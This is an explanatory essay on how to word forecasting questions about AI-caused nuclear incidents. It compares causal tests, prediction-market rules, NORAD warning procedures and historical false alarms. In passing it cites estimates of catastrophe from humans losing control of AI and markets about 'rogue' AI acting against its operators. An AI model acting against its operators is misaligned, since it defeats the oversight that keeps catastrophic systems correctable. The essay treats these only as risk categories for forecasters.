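# Writing forecasting questions about AI's role in nuclear incidents

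## Forecasting questions and nuclear incidents: the basics

A forecasting question is a request for the probability of a future event, with written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding later whether the event happened. Researchers have asked specialists such questions about nuclear war since at least the 1980s, and anyone with an account can now answer them on websites. Questions about whether a nuclear weapon will explode are fairly easy to write because few other events resemble a nuclear explosion, but questions about AI's role in a nuclear crisis are much harder.

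Suppose a forecasting site is running the question "Will there be an AI-caused nuclear incident before January 1, 2030?" In a hypothetical case from March 2028, a missile-warning satellite detects a bright source of heat. A machine-learning classifier, a program trained on past examples to sort sensor readings into categories, labels it a launch. The duty officer doubts the label because an attack with a single missile would make little sense, but reports it up the chain of command as procedure requires. Commanders put part of the nuclear force on alert. Radar finds nothing, and after twenty minutes they stand the force down. Nobody outside the military hears of it until the spring of 2030, when a newspaper prints the story.

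An engineer who read the newspaper would probably say yes, because the classifier was wrong and the officer would have had nothing to report without its label. A retired warning officer could accept the same facts and say no, because the older software would also have raised a false alarm over that heat source. Someone else might blame the commanders, who raised the alert despite a sensible subordinate's doubts. An arms control specialist might object to the term "nuclear incident", since no weapon left its silo. The site's administrators would have resolved the question as No in January 2030, when the public had no sign that anything had happened.

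Here, "AI-caused" conflates two kinds of event. An event is AI-touched if an AI system was in use somewhere in the chain, whether or not it made a difference. An event is AI-caused if it meets a stated causal test, so that it would probably not have happened without the AI system's part. All of these people should agree that the alert was AI-touched. Whether it was AI-caused depends on what the older software would have done and which causal test the question writer chose.

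### The parts of a question

Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, ran a question on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate by the end of 2026. Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation by December 31* reproduces the full wording, which has most of the parts any forecasting question needs.

A question's headline is the short version that people see in a list. On Polymarket, the rules beneath the headline determine the outcome, even if the headline suggests something else. But forecasters skim, so Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, written for the forecasting site's moderators, warns against a headline that makes a stronger or weaker claim than the resolution criteria.

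Under the Polymarket question's criteria, any detonation on Earth or in space was enough for a Yes, including offensive use, tests and accidents. A launched weapon that failed to explode would not have counted, and neither would a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosive. The cause of the detonation did not matter, so a routine underground test would have resolved the question the same way as a detonation after a faulty computer launched a weapon. An event like the 2028 alert would have left the question at No.

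The writer also has to name a source of truth. Polymarket's wording relies on "a preponderance of credible reporting", which works for an explosion but much less well for what happens inside a warning centre. The Metaculus checklist distinguishes forecasting what a source will announce from forecasting what is true. By default, forecasters are predicting what is true, and the named source is a means of finding that out. The checklist also advises against questions that depend on officials' choice of words. Its bad example is whether any US federal body would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. People under pressure pick vague words, and forecasters end up arguing about them. "Will the Pentagon say that AI caused the alert?" has the same problem.

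The question must also specify whether the event only has to happen by the deadline or also has to be public by then. The 2028 alert happened before the deadline but became public after it. The fine print covers the remaining definitions, borderline cases and what to do if the source disappears.

Sometimes the people running a question still have to cancel it without scoring anyone. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but contradict one of the question's assumptions. Conditional questions, which count only if some other event happens first, are also normally annulled when that event does not occur.

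Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. Their automated question-writer had an estimated failure rate of 4%, but that estimate is based on three failures in a hand-checked sample of 100, with an interval from about 1% to 8%. Most of these questions concern ordinary public matters. The failure rate seems likely to be well above 8% for questions about why a classified system misfired.

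Even everyday words can make a question hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear how to settle the bet because the terms did not specify what it means to "regularly sell" something or what counts as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to step in. Metaculus compares criteria to a legal contract for this reason. If two careful readers reasonably interpret a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the average of their forecasts won't be a forecast of either event.

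### The clairvoyance test

The usual test of a forecasting question's wording is whether a clairvoyant who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what the words mean. The test comes from decision analysis, where the clairvoyant knows every event and measurable quantity but exercises no judgment.

That last condition matters most. The clairvoyant can report that the classifier labelled a heat source as a launch, that the alert lasted twenty minutes and that a newspaper printed the story in 2030, but she can't say whether this was an AI-caused nuclear incident. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* gives "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" as an example that fails, because states now fight without declaring war. It also gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" It recommends replacing one big vague question with several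 specific ones.

"Caused" is harder to make precise than "war". A writer can replace "war" with a number of battle deaths, which the clairvoyant can check. A causal claim depends on what would have happened without the classifier, and even a clairvoyant can't observe something that never happens, so the writer has to replace "caused" with something observable.

"Near miss" has a similar problem. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, but does not rate how close each one came, because some specialists think many came very close and others think none has since 1945. This disagreement is convenient for forecasters who want to avoid being wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists "it almost happened" among the classic excuses for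 a failed prediction.

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting questions. Policymakers care whether AI makes nuclear war more likely, but that question is too vague to use in a tournament as it stands. A tournament could ask whether a particular agency will publish a particular report by June, which matters much less to policymakers. Tetlock suggests asking a cluster of small resolvable questions, each of which shifts opinion a little on the big one. He also mentions a fallback, forecasting what a panel of experts will conclude at a later date.

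A human judge may be unable to resolve a question that passes the clairvoyance test. A clairvoyant would know about a nuclear alert on the night it happened, but the judge depends on governments that keep such alerts secret.

### Where people pose the questions

Metaculus asks its users directly for probabilities and scores their accuracy over time. Its community forecast is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Any user can propose a question, volunteer moderators review it, and only the site's administrators can resolve it. Under its guidelines, Metaculus rejects questions that would take more than about 15 minutes to settle unless they are important enough to justify the effort. A question about the cause of a nuclear alert would take longer than that, so it would need to qualify as important enough.

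EA Forum's *Manifold Markets* describes Manifold as a play-money prediction market. Its users write the questions and trade on them in a currency called mana. The person who writes a question usually settles it too, according to CryptoSlate's *Manifold Predictions Review*, though the company can overrule the decision or cancel the question. Someone could therefore post "AI-caused nuclear incident by 2030?" without defining any terms and settle it by personal judgment, so traders would partly be forecasting how that person will decide.

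People bet real money on Polymarket. A winning share pays one dollar, so people read a price of 22 cents as a 22% chance. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it. After a second dispute, holders of a particular cryptocurrency token vote on the outcome. Polymarket says the whole process takes four to six days, which is little time to determine whether a computer error led to a launch. In March 2026, Polymarket took down a nuclear detonation market after critics objected that insiders could profit from such bets, according to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026).

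The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs expert panels. It recruits specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in past tournaments, and asks them for probabilities and their reasons. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a long survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, nearly all of whom returned for a second survey a month later. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote around 4,200 words of explanation. No one can score a forecast about 2045 for a long time, so readers have to judge a panel's probabilities by the forecasters' earlier records and the quality of their arguments.

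### Warning, command and launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems that warn of attack, advise leaders and carry launch orders. The first stage is early warning, in which satellites detect the hot gas of rocket plumes and radars track missiles in flight. Both produce false readings, so operators check whether the two agree.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, reconstruct the American procedure from unclassified accounts, many of them from the 1980s and 1990s. It is a ladder of conferences run by NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command:

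1. An indication from one sensor system opens a Missile Display Conference, in which operators investigate.
2. If a second sensor system corroborates it, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If NORAD then has high confidence in the threat, it calls a Missile Attack Conference and briefs the President and the Secretary of Defense, who decide whether to launch.

The time available for that last decision ranges from about half an hour, for a missile launched from another continent, to effectively none, for one launched from a submarine close to shore.

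Launch on warning means firing back when sensors detect an attack, before the enemy's weapons land. Barrett and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a posture in which either satellite or radar evidence alone is enough to order a launch. They call it launch under attack when both must agree, which filters out more false alarms but leaves less time to respond. In their model, the United States and Russia require both kinds of evidence in calm periods and only one in a crisis. Analysts dispute the real postures, and defence planners may deliberately maintain the uncertainty.

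In such a system, the same classifier error could stop at the first conference in a quiet week but reach a president during a confrontation. So a question about a "false alarm", a mistaken indication of nuclear attack, needs to specify how far the alarm must be escalated to count. The term "nuclear incident" is even broader, covering anything from a false warning to a detonation.

False alarms also long predate machine learning. Barrett and colleagues list causes including weather, a faulty computer chip, wild animals and training tapes loaded at the wrong time. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, retells the episode and argues that AI could raise or lower the risk. A model that recognises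 patterns faster than people could give leaders more time. It could also produce false positives that operators cannot question, because neural networks do not show their reasoning, and it would have very few real nuclear crises to learn from.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate detonation

Barrett and colleagues sort the routes to nuclear use, the most severe kind of incident, by what leaders intended and believed. In an accidental or unauthorized detonation, safeguards or procedures fail and a weapon launches or explodes without direction from leaders. In an inadvertent attack, leaders wrongly conclude that they are under attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. In a deliberate first attack, leaders decide to strike based on accurate information.

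AI could play a part in any of these, most obviously the inadvertent kind, in which a false warning leads to an attack. But the three types don't cover every case. Suppose a leader sees a deepfake (a video fabricated with AI) of a rival general ordering a nuclear strike for the following morning, and decides to strike first. The attack would not be deliberate in this sense, because the information was false, or inadvertent, because the leader did not think an attack was already under way. A question whose answers must cover every case therefore needs a fourth option.

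The types also do not all count as "nuclear war". Baum and colleagues, who work with 14 scenarios, count only attacks by one state on another, so they include an accidental explosion only if it sets off such an attack. An accidental explosion at a missile base could therefore have resolved the Polymarket question as Yes without being a war in their model.

### Why ask about AI separately

Forecasts of nuclear war already exist. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Numerical forecasts are useful because they are harder to misread than verbal ones. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean good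 odds.

An estimate of the total risk, however, does not show how much of that risk involves AI. In the same survey, the median expert thought that a secure crisis communications network among nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by a quarter. Anyone comparing that network with limits on AI in early warning needs a similar figure for AI.

A forecast of AI-caused events gives only part of the information needed to judge how AI affects nuclear risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 3.5% without AI in warning systems, and that adding AI removes 1.5 percentage points of risk from human and mechanical error but adds one point from new errors, for a total of 3%. A perfect forecast of AI-caused catastrophe would be 1%, a third of the remaining risk, even though AI had made the world safer. That 1% could not justify keeping AI out of early warning without an estimate of the disasters AI prevents,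 which leave even less evidence than the ones it causes.

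## Choosing a test for whether AI caused the event

The engineer and the retired warning officer agreed on the facts of the 2028 alert but disagreed about what "caused" should mean. A question writer can settle that in advance by putting a causal test in the resolution criteria, but many don't. On Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether a pandemic that somebody built with AI's help would "even count".

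The tests that people use fall into roughly five kinds. From loosest to strictest, they are:

1. Presence: an AI system was in use somewhere in the chain of events. Anything that passes is AI-touched.
2. Use: someone who made a decision in the chain took the AI system's output into account.
3. Contribution: the AI system played a substantial part, even if the event might have happened anyway.
4. But-for: without the AI system's part, the event would probably not have happened.
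5. Autonomy: the AI system took the decisive step itself, and no human had instructed it to.

Few questions carry these labels, but most wording leans towards one of them. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents uses one of the looser tests. OECD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025) classifies hackers' use of generative AI as an "AI Incident" because AI helped them scale up and speed up their attacks, regardless of whether any particular attack would have happened anyway. A RAND Forecasting Initiative question on cyberattacks uses the phrase "AI-enabled", which could mean that AI made the attack possible or only that the attackers found it useful. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first paper from a monthly survey of experts, uses "solve or substantially assist" to describe AI's part in solving a problem, which is a contribution test.

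### One false alarm, five answers

In 1983, Soviet satellite software mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches, and Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false. If the software had been a neural network that learned to spot rocket plumes from past images, and everything else had happened the same way, would AI have caused the false alarm that reached him?

| Test | What the judge must establish | Answer | What could change the answer |
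|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The network was running that night | Yes | Nothing, once the judge knows the system used a neural network |
| Use | A decision-maker took its output into account | Yes, narrowly | Criteria that count only output the officer acted on, or only decisions by national leaders |
| Contribution | The network played a substantial part | Yes | Very little, since the warning came from the network |
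| But-for | Without the network, there would probably have been no alarm | No | Comparing the network with no warning software at all, instead of with the older software |
| Autonomy | The network took the decisive step without instruction | No | Criteria that count any unexpected behaviour by an AI system |

The but-for answer is unusually secure because the older software processed readings of that sunlight and raised the alarm. A judge in 2030 will usually have to guess how a retired system would have responded to a reading it never received.

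Suppose the officer trusts the network more than he trusted the old software, perhaps because it did well in tests. He reports an attack and the leadership launches. The alarm would still have happened without AI, but the launch would not, because he would not have reported the same warning from the older software. So a question about AI-caused false alarms should resolve No, and a question about AI-caused launches should resolve Yes, even though both are about the same night. The writer therefore has to name the event the test applies to, because "Was AI the cause of the incident?" leaves each forecaster to choose between the alarm and the launch.

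The autonomy test has several conflicting versions. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares questions of this type, describes two on Metaculus about disasters that follow an AI malfunction. They require an AI system "behaving unexpectedly" and exclude disasters that result from human orders or from negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. Nobody ordered the network to report five missiles, so the 1983 case might pass as a malfunction, even though the network was doing the job its operators gave it. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* also excludes incidents in which the operators knew about the risk and ignored it. Everyone who runs a missile-warning system knows that it produces false alarms, so hardly any false alarm could qualify under a rule like that.

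American courts usually require a plaintiff in a negligence case to show that the harm was foreseeable, which Abungu (2026) argues makes it too hard to win cases over opaque AI systems. An unforeseeable AI failure is thus among the hardest to sue over, although it is among the easiest to count in the rogue-AI market. A writer who borrows the phrase "proximate cause" from the law should state whether the test includes foreseeability.

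The order of the ladder is also only approximate. If an AI rostering program had put a more credulous officer on duty in Petrov's place that night, and that officer had reported an attack, the launch that followed would pass the but-for test, because Petrov would have prevented it. But few people would call the rostering program a substantial contributor.

### The but-for clause of the 2022 tournament

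The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and experts about catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons and other sources. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, wrote up its AI results. lbiii (2024) later used the tournament's causal clause in a Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, which 76 forecasters put at 2%. The clause covers events that would not have happened, or would have been "extremely unlikely to occur", without AI's substantial involvement during the preceding year.

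"Extremely unlikely" makes the tournament's clause stricter than an ordinary but-for test. If an alert had a 95% chance of happening one night with a neural network in the warning system, and would have had a 20% chance with the older software, then it probably would not have happened without the network, so AI caused it in the ordinary sense. But a 20% chance isn't extremely unlikely, so the alert doesn't meet the clause.

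The word "substantial" excludes the rostering program. The one-year window excludes distant causes, but the clause doesn't specify when AI's involvement ends. If an AI tool introduced a flaw into a radar's design in 2027 and the flaw set off an alarm in 2030, one forecaster could say AI was last involved in 2027, while another could say it was still involved because the flawed design was operating on the night of the alarm.

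The tournament's nuclear question has the same clause, with nuclear weapons in place of AI, and adds a rule of thumb that the weapons were not a proximate cause if they could have "failed unexpectedly" without dramatically reducing the probability of the event. This is easy to apply to a bomb, because the only failure that matters is not exploding. But a warning classifier can fail either by staying silent or by reporting missiles that don't exist. In the 1983 case the false report was the failure, so a judge who imagines the classifier failing must first decide which failure to imagine.

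Silence is the natural choice. It would have prevented the alarm if the older software had been switched off, but if that software was still running as a backup, the alarm would have reached Petrov anyway. Also, the rule of thumb can exclude a cause but can't establish one. In the example with the 95% and 20% chances, removing the network would dramatically reduce the probability of an alert, so the rule allows the network as a possible cause, but the clause excludes it.

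The nuclear and AI questions use parallel clauses, so a single event can satisfy both. For example, a nuclear war that began with an AI system's false alarm would be both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe. Hadshar lists nuclear weapons among the mechanisms forecasters gave for an AI catastrophe, so at least some forecasters had such cases in mind.

### A market that leaves out most warning software

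Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* also uses a but-for test, but with different limits and no one-year window. It covers a single incident that does at least $1 billion of damage, counting each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough. The incident must be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output, and one that would not have happened without the AI.

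The Manifold market excludes traditional bugs and simple narrow-purpose models, and its creator gives text recognition and speech recognition as examples of such models. A network that looks for rocket plumes also does one narrow job, so on a literal reading the market could resolve No even if such a network started a nuclear war. The creator might well decide that a missile-warning network isn't "simple", though traders have to guess. In October 2025 they gave a 71% chance of a qualifying incident by the end of 2030, but that figure has little bearing on early warning.

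The market is clearer than the tournament about what to compare the AI with. Its examples include a strike by AI-led military hardware that the operators didn't intend, provided that the strike would not have happened under manual control. The market also has no autonomy requirement, since its creator has said that a disaster still counts if a human orders it and leaves the planning to the AI. A strike like that could count in the market and fail both of the Metaculus malfunction questions.

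Other writers use a test of fault instead of a counterfactual. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*, which copies a question by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, treats an AI system as the cause if it is legally or morally at fault. If a bridge designed by an AI collapses, the AI is at fault if no human reviewed the design, but if a human engineer reviewed and approved it, the engineer is at fault. Officers in a nuclear warning centre review reports as part of their job, so under this rule AI could hardly ever be the cause of a nuclear alert, however bad its output.

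A writer can also ask whether people blame AI for the event. On Metaculus, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country...* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack by the end of 2024, and it resolved No. Newspapers make attribution fairly easy to check, but forecasters then have to predict partly what journalists and officials will say. Blame can also differ from causation. One Manifold market, which requires that people blame an AI system for the deaths, would add up the deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars until they reached 1,000, even if the fleet were safer than human drivers. Under a but-for test that compared the fleet with human drivers, the fleet would have saved lives.

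### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test is the best default for a question about AI-caused events because it comes closest to what people usually mean by "caused." It gives the wrong answer in a few predictable situations, but a writer can deal with most of them in the fine print.

The but-for test fails when an event has two sufficient causes. For example, a neural network might misread a satellite image in the same minute that a faulty chip makes a radar computer report incoming missiles, when commanders would have raised the alert on either report. The alert would still have happened without either one of the errors, so under the but-for test neither caused it, which is absurd. Lawyers know the same problem from the case of two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either fire would have destroyed it.

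Whether the problem arises depends on the warning system's rules. If commanders act only when satellites and radar agree, as Barrett and colleagues assume for calm periods, then removing either error prevents the alert, and both are but-for causes. In a crisis, when one kind of evidence is enough, neither error is a but-for cause. The same two errors would therefore resolve a question as Yes in a calm period and No in a crisis. RadarFirst's *Special Considerations* (2026), a guide from a company that sells incident-management software, recommends starting with the but-for test and then asking whether AI materially contributed. A simpler fix for a forecasting question is to tell the judge to disregard the other false warning and then apply the but-for test to the AI system.

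The 1983 case raises a different difficulty because a non-AI system would have made the same error. No seems to be the right answer for that event, but it can be misleading about AI's effect over time. Suppose the old software would produce four false alarms in a decade and the neural network produces six, including three that the old software would also have produced. A but-for question would count the other three as caused by AI. But the network also prevented one of the old software's alarms, so the net increase is two. Anyone who wants the net figure should ask about the total number of alarms before and after the change.

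Causation is harder to judge when an AI fails to warn of a problem. If a network meant to flag faulty sensor readings misses one, removing the network would not have helped, because nothing would then have flagged the reading. The network therefore doesn't seem to be a cause, but the military may have installed it in place of analysts who would have spotted the fault. RadarFirst's list of ways AI can contribute to harm includes failing to prevent it, but that can't be enough by itself, or every AI system that might have helped and didn't would be a cause.

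What this case needs is a baseline, a statement of what would have been there instead of the AI. The judge could compare the actual events with a world in which the AI was absent, one in which its predecessor was still in place, or one in which the AI worked as its makers intended. The last of these would make AI the cause of the 1983 alarm, because a network that worked properly would have ignored the sunlight. It measures whether the AI failed, and that is a different matter from whether using AI made things worse. For most questions about nuclear warning the predecessor is the best choice, and the criteria might read:

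*An alert is AI-caused if it would probably not have happened had the operators still been using the method that the AI system replaced or, if it replaced nothing, had they worked without it. If another false warning was also enough to set off the alert, leave that warning out when applying this test.*

This wording becomes less reliable the longer the predecessor has been out of use. Ten years after a military retires its old software, few people will be able to say what that software would have done.

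No fine print in a forecasting question deals with slow causes. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives the example of boost-glide weapons, which fly low and manoeuvre using AI-enabled guidance. Defenders detect them late, which can cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Suppose a president has six minutes to judge a false warning, and launches when another six minutes would have shown him it was false. The enemy's AI-guided missiles affected his decision because he knew about them, but they never left their bases. Their guidance systems weren't running at any point in the chain of events, so this war fails even the presence test.

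Arms racing is even slower. AI Frontiers describes the battleship race between Britain and Germany as a contributing factor in the First World War, and most people would accept something like that. But a forecasting question on whether the war "would not have happened but for battleships" would have been unworkable, because a judge could not have settled it.

### Risks that run through human choices

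AI Frontiers argues that governments will not hand launch decisions to machines, mainly because political leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives. It argues that AI still raises the risk of nuclear war by feeding an arms race, adding to misperception and overconfidence, and leaving people less time to think. In each case a human decides to launch. If this is correct, the strict tests would be a poor guide to the risk. Forecasts on a question with an autonomy test would stay near zero year after year, and readers might take comfort from them while the danger grew.

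RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* agrees that the main effect will be on human thinking, though it is more hopeful about the result. It describes simulations of future wars in which language models play out crises hundreds of times. First use of nuclear weapons tended to come when a side was about to lose a conventional campaign, well before its national survival was at stake, and it often stayed limited. RUSI thinks such work could help leaders see where escalation runs out of control. It could also persuade a leader that a limited strike will stay limited. If he then orders one, AI will have shaped his decision through a briefing he read the year before and perhaps no longer remembers.

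*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay addressed to a grantmaker, gives figures for roughly estimating how much an autonomy test would miss. It puts the chance of a catastrophe related to advanced AI at 26.0%, of which 9.1 points come from humans losing control of AI and 16.9 points from everything else, including disasters that AI makes worse. On those figures, a question restricted to AI acting against its operators' wishes would capture about a third of the risk. The estimates are the essayists' judgements about every kind of catastrophe, so the share for nuclear war could be quite different. If AI Frontiers is right about leaders, it would be much lower than a third.

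The reply is that a loose test soon counts everything. AI Frontiers itself reports that all sides used AI in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, and that most military AI does support work such as logistics and medicine. Had that war produced a nuclear alert, the alert would have been AI-touched whatever set it off. In general,

P(AI-touched crisis) = P(crisis) × P(AI somewhere in the chain, given a crisis).

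As militaries adopt AI, the probability that a given crisis involves AI approaches one. If the chance of a crisis is 10% and AI would be involved 95% of the time, the chance of a crisis involving AI is 9.5%, nearly the same as the chance of any crisis. Forecasters would therefore learn little about AI's role from a Yes.

Both sides' objections are valid, and I don't think any single wording avoids both. The practical answer is to ask two questions about the same event, one with a presence test and one with a but-for test, and publish the forecasts together. If the forecasts are 9% and 2%, forecasters expect that most of the crises with AI in the chain would have happened without it. Slow causes need another approach, because they can operate without being part of any chain. Researchers can ask forecasters how likely a nuclear war is if AI advances quickly and how likely it is if AI advances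 slowly, then compare the answers, so no judge has to decide what caused a war. But a world of rapid AI progress may differ in other ways too, and the comparison attributes the effects of all those differences to AI.

### Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used that approach between May 19 and June 10, 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the survey's ninth wave asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about disasters of two sizes. The smaller was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted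 military systems.

At Manifold's rate of $10 million a death, the 50-death threshold equals $500 million, which is 1/200 of the damage threshold. Fifty deaths is also a small number in a war, so the definition of "AI-driven" matters a great deal for AI-assisted weapons. One airstrike planned with the help of AI could be enough to meet the death threshold under a presence test, but would not be under an autonomy test.

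The panel forecast the larger disaster, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress. In 2030, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. The median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause under rapid progress was 15%. The institute also divided each respondent's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk, and the median share among experts was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress.

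The institute's summary calls the smaller event "AI-driven", and calls the catastrophe "AI-related" in some places and "directly caused by AI" in another. These phrases suggest different tests, since AI might have played only a minor part in an "AI-related" war, while a war "directly caused by AI" has to meet at least a but-for test. The full question text on the panel's website determines which test applies, and anyone who quotes the 67% should quote that text with it.

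Respondents who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share thought that other routes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, remain dangerous by themselves. Part of this is a disagreement about the future, but part may come from using different tests. AI can be entangled in a war without causing it, so a forecaster who reasons from entanglement may be applying a presence test where a colleague applies a but-for test. The 67% and 30% figures probably reflect both kinds of disagreement. In the rapid scenario, where AI is everywhere, a presence test would raise the share automatically.

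Shares under a but-for test can add up to more than 100% because one war can have several necessary causes. Other causes can therefore account for more than 33% of the risk even when AI accounts for 67%. Of the 15 points of total risk under rapid progress, 10 are related to AI. If 4 of those 10 come from nuclear wars that an AI error sets off, and another 3 points come from nuclear wars without AI, then nuclear weapons account for 7 of the 15 points, or 47%, while AI still accounts for 67%.

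A Metaculus question on the same subject is worded differently. It is about whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will result "principally" from the deployment of AI systems, which rules out two equal causes. The forecast was 27% when lbiii's question listed it as related, close to the panel's figure for slow progress. The forecasters were different people and were not asked to assume any rate of progress, so the wording can only be part of the explanation.

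Wording doesn't explain all of the difference between the forecasts. Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that, before 2032, an AI malfunction would precipitate an event that kills at least 100 people or does $1 billion of damage. That question has a stricter causal test than "AI-driven" suggests and a deadline 19 years earlier than the panel's, though its damage threshold is much lower. The two groups also seem to have different expectations about AI.

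### What counts as AI

Each of the five tests uses the term "AI system", so the criteria have to define it too. A definition by technique covers software that learned its behaviour from data rather than following rules engineers wrote. This clearly separates the neural network from the 1983 software, and an expert with access to the code could apply it. But it ignores how much control the software has. It would probably exclude Boeing's MCAS, a flight-control program with no known machine learning that pushed down the noses of two 737 MAX airliners before they crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. It would also include a simple statistical formula that engineers fitted to data in the 1990s.

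A definition by function covers any software that does a certain job, such as classifying sensor readings or acting without human approval. It would include MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX and the Soviet early-warning system that gave a false alarm in 1983, so the question would be about automation rather than AI. Sometimes the writer wants that. If a weapon fires without a human decision, most readers won't care whether a neural network or a hand-written rule fired it. A definition by technique is better for false alarms, where the worry is that neural networks make new and unexplained errors.

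Adjectives don't narrow either definition much. The $1 billion market requires a "sufficiently advanced" model, but a model that seems advanced when a question opens may no longer seem so when it closes. Another market, Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable...*, concerns deaths from "agentic" AI. A trader had to ask whether a hundred deaths from medical AI errors would count or whether AI had to blow up an office building.

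The writer can instead attach a dated list, for example of every warning and command system that a government or its contractors had publicly described as using machine learning by the day the question opened. A judge can check whether a system is on the list in minutes. The list will miss secret systems, which may be the ones that matter. It will also become outdated, so it suits a question that closes in two years better than one that closes in 2050. It works best as a set of examples attached to a definition based on technique. For the 2028 alert, the writer could define AI as software that classifies sensor readings using parameters it learned from data, name the known systems that qualify, include their successors, and exclude fixed thresholds that engineers set by hand.

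## Writing questions about false alarms

False alarms range from mistaken readings that a technician dismisses after checking a second screen to warnings that leave a president deciding whether to fire. American warning crews handled the mild kind every day in the late 1970s, so a question that counted every mistaken reading would have deserved a forecast of nearly 100%. No false alarm is publicly known to have led to a launch order, so a question that counted only those would have deserved one close to zero. A useful question has to set its threshold somewhere between the two, whatever causal test it uses.

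### A severity ladder

The outcomes below run from mildest to worst. The counts are from the United States in the late 1970s and 1980, a period for which the government has released unusual detail.

| Rung | What happens | How often | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor indication | Equipment reports a possible missile and operators check it | 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979, 69 in the first half of 1980 | Almost nothing, apart from totals published later |
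| Formal threat assessment | Senior officers join a call to judge whether the attack is real | Two in 1979, two or three in the first half of 1980 | Sometimes a leak or a congressional report, sometimes nothing for decades |
| Leader informed | The head of state or government hears of a possible attack | No known American case | The leader's own account, or an aide's memoirs |
| Forces alerted | Commanders send crews to their aircraft or launch command planes | At least three times between November 1979 and June 1980 | Aircraft movements, which many people witness |
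| Launch ordered | Someone with the authority orders a nuclear launch | Never, as far as is known | Everything, unless someone cancels the order in time |

Most of these figures come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, in which Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated two false alerts from June 1980. They counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences in eighteen months, about seven a day. Crews held these when a sensor picked up something harmless or when they changed a sensor's settings. Another 147 conferences dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. There were four threat assessment conferences in the same period, about one for every 37 possible threats.

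Official sources disagree even about these numbers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, lists five threat assessment conferences because it includes the alarm of June 6, 1980. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), put the same alarm below that level. For 1977 to 1983, Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), the online companion to their model of inadvertent war, gives either zero or two such conferences a year. But in *Daily Report Item* (1978), William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, recorded a seven-minute conference on June 21, 1978, over a computer mistake at a radar site and called it the third that year. The government cleared his memo for full release only in 2013. Using the published series to settle a question about 1978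 would have given the wrong answer.

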